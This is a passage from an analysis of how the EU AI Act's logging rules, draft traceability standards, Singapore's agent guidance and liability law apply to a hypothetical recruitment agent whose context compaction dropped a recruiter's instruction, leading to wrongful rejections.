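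A provider could argue that legislators would have included the same requirement for other systems if they had wanted those systems to keep their inputs. A regulator could reply that Article 12 calls for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. An agent that relies on a shortened history risks losing an instruction, and often only the model's input can show the loss. The regulator's reading seems better suited to agents, but the text doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

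Even a duty to keep "input data" might not cover the shortened context. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. If the harness and the model together form the system, the recruiter's original message is input data, but the shortened context is an intermediate product. A log could therefore include every message the recruiter sent and still not show what was in the model's context when it briefed the subagent.

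The three provisions also don't mention compaction or require logs to include the text before and after it. They don't specify how to link several agents' logs or protect them with hash chains or signatures.

### New dates and new powers

The logging duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. National Law Review reports that the Act's core requirements have not changed.

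Systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the recruitment agents go on sale in 2027, a later change to their compaction method might end the exemption, especially if the change affects which instructions the agents retain.

The amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, fine the companies it supervises for incomplete answers and order them to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. But a retention order can't recover an input that the harness never saved.

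### Logging standards are still drafts

Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has referenced in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards on subjects including record-keeping, according to its *General FAQ*.

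In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the Act's first supporting standard, which covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has now referenced it in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives companies a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but not with the logging rules.

Two logging standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The catalogue entries for their European editions give publication dates in May and June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin.

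The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let the provider or an authority check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a weaker test than showing what information an agent had, because a harness that drops the recruiter's rule may be working exactly like the version on the market.

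Other parts of the draft are more useful. The events it describes can include changes to the data a system is processing, which would seem to cover compaction. The provider sets the level of traceability, but if harm could be irreversible, logs must last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For an agent that deletes files, that could take much longer than six months.

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), bases the choice of events on risk. In the November 2025 version, providers must log inputs or outputs that are relevant to detecting those events. They may also log communication between a system and its components, which could include the text a harness sends to a model. The provider has to justify its criteria in the technical documentation, so an investigator could at least find out why it didn't log compaction. According to the draft, developers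 often can't know what is important to log until the system is running.

### Keeping one trail across several agents

A conference that Singapore organised in May 2026 produced a report with guidance on AI agents. Over 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including company researchers, academics and government specialists. The report recommends that agent developers log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, and how retrieved information influenced decisions. It also recommends that deployers adapt the logging to their own use and protect the records from tampering.

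When several agents work together, the guidance makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. The guidance is not legally binding, so it carries no fines for poor records.

The assignment makes sense because the orchestrator's operator handles both the outgoing briefs and the incoming reports. In the recruitment example, the operator could give every brief an identifier, link it to the model call that produced the brief, and attach the same identifier to the subagent's records. An investigator could then trace the missing rule from the subagent's input back to the orchestrator's summary.

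If another company runs the subagent, however, the operator may receive only its final message. A contract would have to give the operator access to the rest of the record, or at least require the other company to keep it. Keeping the record doesn't make the operator liable for everything in it.

### Who has to pay

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act doesn't set out who must compensate the rejected applicants. They would have to rely on other law, such as employment law, negligence or product liability.

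Requiring proof for compensation can discourage harness developers from keeping good records, since a developer that saves every input may be creating evidence against itself. Without those records, applicants can't prove their case. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, partly addresses this. A court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to produce relevant evidence it was ordered to disclose. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

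The directive covers personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Permanently deleted personal emails might qualify, but a missed job interview wouldn't.

The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whereas the Singapore guidance assigns the work of keeping records. The US proposal was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

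The 60 applicants look like the third parties such a law would protect, since they never chose to use the agents. It is less clear which developer would pay. The model sent the rejections because another company's harness had removed the rule, so the answer would depend largely on whether "developer" covers the harness developer, the model provider or both. The companies might also dispute whether the action was unintended, because the subagent followed its brief.

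### Developers, deployers or users?

Developers have the most control over the loss of information. They choose when to compact the context, which prompt to use and what to log, and one fix protects all their customers. Reinserting rules worked in Chen's tests, so developers can't easily claim that they could do nothing about the loss.

Developers don't know what each customer has at stake, and no summary of limited length can keep every detail, so making developers liable for any lost fact would penalise them for something they can't avoid. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for avoidable failures, such as relying on the summariser to preserve explicit standing instructions, not telling customers about compaction, or keeping too few records to show what the model received.

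Deployers know the stakes and decide what an agent may do. The employer could have required approval for every rejection, which would have protected the applicants even if the summary dropped the rule. Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them. If deployers have reason to think that normal use may create a risk covered by the Act, as an employer does once it has seen rules disappear, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.

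But Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and an employer can't plan for compaction if those instructions don't mention it. Approving every minor action would remove much of the benefit of using agents. The case for holding deployers responsible is strongest when an action is consequential and hard to reverse.

Users know what they want, can state it clearly, and may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong. In a hypothetical example from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system uses an assistant to draft notes after patients' visits, and clinicians remain responsible for checking the drafts. Some patients' follow-up care is then delayed, and the health system investigates whether the drafts left out recommendations.

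Clinicians checking a draft will find it harder to notice a missing sentence than to correct a wrong one. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that investigators find out how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits, to help show whether they were really checking them. The recruiter had even less opportunity to check, because they couldn't see the summary and the rejections went out without a draft to review.

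In this case, the harness developer should be responsible for losing the rule, and the employer for letting agents reject people without approval. The recruiter gave a clear instruction and should not be held responsible, unless the harness displayed a warning that chat instructions might not last and provided a safe place to store them.
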